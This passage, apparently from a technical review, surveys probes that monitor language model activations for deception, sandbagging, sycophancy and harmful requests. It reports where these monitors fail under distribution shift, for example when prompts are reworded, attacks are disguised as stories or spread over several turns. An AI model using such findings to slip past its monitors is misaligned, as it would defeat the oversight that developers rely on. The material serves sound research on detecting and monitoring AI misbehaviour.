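Transfer sometimes failed altogether, although the target model contained the signal. Transferred probes that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on that model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe from another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, which itself picked the correct one of two answers only 55.8% of the time.

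Probes for the correct answer transferred better to more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between transfer performance and the target model's accuracy across 36 combinations of model and question set. This is probably because the transferred probes mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose, which is usually the correct one in an accurate model. This would also fit the results for models of different sizes. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe, but a probe from the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one.

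### Stitching related models

Another approach is to learn a map between two models' activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for models of different sizes from the same family. They ran the same text through both models and fitted an affine map in each direction between their residual streams. The loss penalised errors in each map and in mapping activations to the other model and back. These maps resemble those between layers of a single model and likewise need no labels.

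They trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes/no tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160M's activations after mapping these down to the smaller model's space. Average accuracy was similar to that of probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. If the map is Ph + b, the transferred probe's score is

w·(Ph + b) = (Pᵀw)·h + w·b

This is an ordinary linear probe, with weights Pᵀw, on the larger model. It can read only the directions that P preserves, at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768. As with principal components, this restriction is set without the labels, so it cannot be adjusted to fit noise in them, but it excludes anything that only the larger model represents. Chen and colleagues cite the same limit as a partial explanation for why sparse autoencoders transferred from a smaller model reconstruct a larger model's activations poorly.

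A map that fits the activations more closely does not necessarily transfer probes better, as the subtitle of *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) states. The study uses unlabelled neutral text to compare relative representations with Procrustes alignment, which finds the best rotation from one model's activations to another's. If activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a map that reproduces the first perfectly and loses the second explains 99% of the variance but ruins any probe that reads the second. A map that explains less of the variance but preserves some of both coordinates would work better for that probe.

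## Transfer of probes across datasets and tasks

A probe can be accurate on held-out data from one dataset and still fail on another if it has learned a cue that accompanies the label only in the first. For example, if every harmful prompt in a dataset begins with "How to" and no harmless prompt does, a probe can succeed by detecting "How to". Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces overfitting to noise, but the new examples also contain the cue, so the probe still relies on it.

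Suppose coordinate 1 of an activation carries the property and coordinate 2 carries a cue. The yes and no averages differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 4 on the second, and within each class both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to (1, 2), and more data only brings the fitted weights closer to these. A ridge penalty shrinks both weights in proportion, so it doesn't help either. These are the resulting AUROCs:

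| Cue in the test data | Probe on both coordinates | Probe on coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated to the label and constant | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Reversed | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The probe that uses the cue looks better on data like the training data. An AUROC close to 0 on other data means the probe still separates the two classes but ranks them in the wrong order.

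Limiting a probe's capacity does not reliably prevent it from performing worse on new datasets. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and non-linear probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes by agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average score was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mix of collections, and 0.379 when the test collection was missing from the training data. All five types of probe scored lower on the missing collection.

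Part of that loss arose because the collections also differ in how people rated the essays. The score of a classifier that used only essay, sentence and word lengths fell too, from about 0.45 to 0.34. But the probes' lead over this classifier shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of the gain from using activations did not carry over to new collections.

### Text-only baselines

One way to look for easy cues is to train a classifier on the words alone, commonly logistic regression on TF-IDF features. These features count words and word pairs in a text and give less weight to those found in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common class.

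Probes sometimes outperform TF-IDF only slightly. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap is larger for sentiment, where *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for probes transferred between models and 0.83 for TF-IDF. The paper attributes the difference to things like sarcasm and negation.

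A probe that ties with a text baseline may or may not rely on the same words. Finding out requires test data where the wording doesn't reliably indicate the property. Probes sometimes beat text baselines on such data. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 62% for two text-based classifiers.

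Probes for harmful requests did much worse in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100%, usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the structure, the figure rose to between 83 and 100% on the two datasets tested. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the form of the request, which they could do because the harmless training examples came from separate collections with a different style.

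Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on new datasets, where accuracy on harmful prompts sometimes fell below 1%. Each of these datasets contains only one class, so a shifted threshold could cause a large drop even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because in 9 of 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe did worse at the chosen threshold than flagging prompts at random. It flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in one new dataset (Dolly) than of the harmful prompts in another (HarmBench).

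*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found the same dependence on text in probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and the bias probe had 0.58, compared with 0.74.

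*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes of malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10, after the most predictive words were removed. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so something in the remaining text pushed its scores in the wrong direction. Probes can also rely on layout. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test respond mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts.

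### Stress tests of lie detectors

Removing words can change a text in unintended ways. A cleaner test reverses one suspected cue at a time, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) do in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They built three small datasets in which true answers go with the opposite of a cue that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the wrong answer more probable.
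- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

They also collected 8,916 replies from three models, some as an ordinary assistant and some while playing characters such as a flat-earther. To stop probes from simply detecting the character's prompt, they placed the true and the false replies after the same prompt. These are some of the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that a probe ranks every true answer above every false one:

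| Probe's training data | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
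| True and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four are existing probes. The one with by far the most training data had the lowest compliance score of all, 0.032, while a probe built from a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers scored 0.046. Scores this close to 0 suggest that the probes separated the answers by whether they followed the instruction. Honest replies in ordinary training data also tend to be compliant, so no amount of such data would help a probe distinguish honesty from compliance.

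The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. It was trained on data like the first row's, plus one extra topic and questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The correct answer to these questions breaks the instruction and is also less likely, so the probe can't rely on either cue. Its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on role-played falsehoods is better evidence, although the true replies in that test also go against the system prompt.

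Whether a role-played falsehood counts as a lie depends on the definition. The study's definition includes any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe for intent to deceive could reasonably classify some of these statements differently. The compliance test avoids this ambiguity. There are probably also more cues to find, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored only 0.171 on the role-played replies.

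### Training on one kind of truth or on many

A lie detector may fail on a new kind of lie because the model has no general representation of truth, or because the training data didn't single out the general direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also used several sets of lies told by the model, including a sycophantic set in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user.

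Each probe scored above 0.95 on held-out data from its own domain, and probes for the five kinds of statement transferred well to one another. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did equally badly on a set where the user had asked for false statements, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on that reversed set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

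A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. So one linear direction can work for all of them, even though training on one domain doesn't find it. Adding data from other domains can help even when adding more from the same domain doesn't, because a cue that works in one domain reduces accuracy in another. But this probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

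A probe's success across datasets also does not show that the model itself uses a general direction for truth. One weight vector can combine several separate directions, as a probe trained on many layers can. Ying and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their steering results on Llama-3.1-8B. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers when added to the activations, while the general direction slightly decreased it.

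Later training can also make a model represent one kind of lie less like the others. Probes trained on the ordinary statements (without the ethical ones) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. A developer who tests transfer only on a base model could therefore overestimate how well probes transfer in the chat version.

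An earlier test, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, had more optimistic results. It trained probes on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat and compared their accuracy on every other dataset with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes recovered over 80% of that accuracy on average. A reader pointed out in the comments that this measure can be generous. If the best probe for a yes/no dataset is 62.5% accurate, random guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy.

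### Why weighting by covariance predicts transfer

Because the ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors ignores the activations, the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues instead uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the bottom is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

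One study compared each transferred probe with a probe trained on the target dataset. One measure of the similarity between the two probes predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can differ widely in the other directions without their scores differing much.

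In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), the authors explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Suppose that the classes have equal size and that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Then

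AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe trained on the target data separates the classes almost perfectly, its similarity to the transferred probe is about

s / √(4 + s²)

Both quantities rise quickly at first and then level off, so a graph of AUROC against similarity is nearly a straight line:

| s | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
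| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Each increase of 0.1 in similarity adds almost 0.06 to the AUROC.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because a target probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that nearly match the labels. The similarity is then close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels, which should track AUROC. Computing the similarity requires labelled target data, as Ying and colleagues note, and anyone with those labels can measure AUROC directly. The similarity is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

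The relationship held across three models, several layers and three groups of tasks, with an R² of at least 0.93, while the R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. It was weaker when the target probe was a plain difference of class averages (0.79) or when Σ included only the variation within classes (0.83). The theory also predicts that the slope changes when one class is much rarer than the other, as is normal for a monitor.

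### Choosing a subspace that transfers

One remedy for a probe that puts weight on cues is to remove the directions that carry them before training. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, using principal components as the directions. They trained deception probes on 231 role-playing replies and tested them on three other datasets: one in which the model acts as a trader and reports on its own insider trading, one in which it answers a question about that trading, and one that contains sandbagging.

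An ordinary probe on all dimensions already transferred well to the questions about insider trading, with an AUROC of 0.874. On the other two datasets there was more to gain:

| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions, trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| PCs chosen by description, trained on role-play | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| PCs chosen with target labels, trained on role-play | 0.929 | 0.832 |
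| Top 100 PCs, trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose components. They started with none and repeatedly added the component, from the top 100, that most improved AUROC on the target dataset, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. They scored the resulting probe on target examples that the search had not used.

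This shows that a small transferable subspace exists, but selecting components this way isn't a practical way to avoid collecting labels. The choice of 15 components from 100 can convey up to 58 bits about the target labels, and a researcher who has those labels can train a probe on them directly.

The same components are hard to find without target labels. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on the two harder datasets. Choosing the components that mattered most to the role-play probe did no better than using all dimensions. Even choosing those that mattered most to a probe trained on the target worked poorly. On sandbagging, a probe trained on role-play in that subspace did worse than chance. A component can separate the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, and training on role-play then gives it a weight with the wrong sign for the target.

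For each component, Yoo and Skapars then gave a language model the eight role-playing examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that the model rated 6, its highest rating, in both of two runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details.

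This method uses no target data. It closed 78% of the gap to the label-based choice on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The 19 components beat the top 19 by variance on both these datasets and the other 81 components on all three. But the ratings are unreliable. The language model gave a 3 to a component it described as mostly about medical leave, yet the label-based search had picked that component for two of the three targets. This evidence comes from one model and one source dataset.

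Another approach is to build the subspace from data where the cues vary less. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and its default assistant, answering the same ten questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of those averages. Since every character answered the same questions, differences in topic largely cancelled out. They did the same for sycophancy with other characters and questions.

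They then trained probes on only the first three of these components and tested them on five deception and five sycophancy datasets. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. Performance sometimes fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the ordinary probes had been using that dataset's cues. A combined set of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

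Any projection to a few dimensions limits what a probe can fit, so the gain could come from the lower dimension alone. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the persona components with random subspaces and with the principal components of each training dataset, but they show the results in charts and don't state the margins. The random subspaces in the separate deception and sycophancy tests have only one dimension, so they are a fair comparison for one persona component but not for three. The ordinary probes also used scikit-learn's default penalty with as few as 84 training examples, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

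Yoo and Skapars's comparisons between subspaces of equal dimension are the clearest evidence that the choice of subspace matters as well as its dimension. When training labels were wrong, keeping the top components worked because they held most of the difference between classes. But a dataset-wide cue can vary as strongly as the property itself, so variance doesn't distinguish the two. Outside information about which contrasts should persist seems to help, whether it comes from labels in another domain, descriptions or a controlled set of characters.

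Another approach changes the activations and leaves the probe as it is. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. They trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. An instruction asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already near its ceiling.

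Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" helped nearly as much, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Adding an unrelated sentence had no clear effect on Llama but raised Gemma's score by 1.3 points, so part of Gemma's gain comes from adding any text. On Gemma, the instruction also seems to make the directions for different datasets more similar. Probes tested on a source they weren't trained on improved from 0.74 to 0.93. But the average can hide failures. On Llama, an instruction just to read the message carefully lowered the score on one dataset from 83 to 63.

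### Attention probes and the capacity of pooling

Most of the probes so far read one token or an average over tokens. An attention probe with one head instead gives a prompt with activations h₁ to hₙ the score

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much each token counts. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the result is an ordinary probe on the average activation. If q is large, the probe's output depends almost entirely on the token with the highest q·h. With several heads, each has its own q and v, and the probe adds their scores.

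This gives the probe more capacity, both because it doubles the number of parameters and because the score is no longer linear in the activations, which now also determine the weights aⱼ. The probe can learn to pick out a particular word by one feature and score it by another. That helps if the property shows up in only a few tokens, but it also makes it easier for the probe to learn a cue specific to the dataset.

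EleutherAI compared attention probes with simpler probes on two collections of classification tasks. On the first, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat probes on the average token, while those with one head had mixed results. On the second, eight-head probes had no clear advantage over last-token probes. EleutherAI's attention probe includes a learned weighting towards earlier or later tokens, so it can imitate a last-token probe exactly. When it sometimes did worse, the cause must therefore have been the training process or overfitting. The average-token probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW, which was used to train the attention probes, so comparisons that use the same optimiser for both can favour the attention probe.

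### The Gemini probes under distribution shift

Pooling matters a great deal when prompts are much longer than those in a monitor's training data. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 short prompts and conversations to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long test prompts contained up to a million tokens of code, sometimes with a harmful request inserted.

Averaging probe scores across a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest token score avoids this but causes more false alarms. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering at least one. Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises. Their MultiMax probe adds up the highest token score from each of several heads. Their rolling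 attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
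|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

Ordinary overfitting explains little of the failure to transfer from short prompts to long ones. Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set. Their attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts because it had learned to combine tokens in a way that worked only for short ones.

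The table allows a rough comparison between better architecture and more varied data. Starting from the plain attention probe, the rolling windows lowered the overall error by 0.89 points without any long training prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data, with the architecture unchanged, lowered it by 1.15 points but required 22 times the training resources. The architecture change therefore achieved most of the same gain with far fewer resources. This was possible because the researchers knew in advance what would change and designed the pooling for it. If nobody has anticipated the shift, varied data may be the only one of the two options available.

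The gain over the linear probe is probably overstated. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes its probe's low score to training settings tuned for larger probes. Attention probes scored 0.975 on the same tasks, so they still beat logistic regression, but by a much smaller margin. These tasks had no distribution shift between training and test data, so the extra capacity also helped without one.

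Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for new probe designs. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at ideas similar to those in MultiMax. The final design had an overall error of 2.53. It improved less on the test data than on the validation data, partly because the search had favored designs that scored well by chance due to their random starting weights. Searching over architectures can overfit in the same way as choosing a layer by its score.

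None of these changes made the probes robust against deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included 41 examples of that kind. Kramár and colleagues get the best results by combining the two classifiers, using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the remaining 8% or so of prompts. The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide, and it cost around a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.
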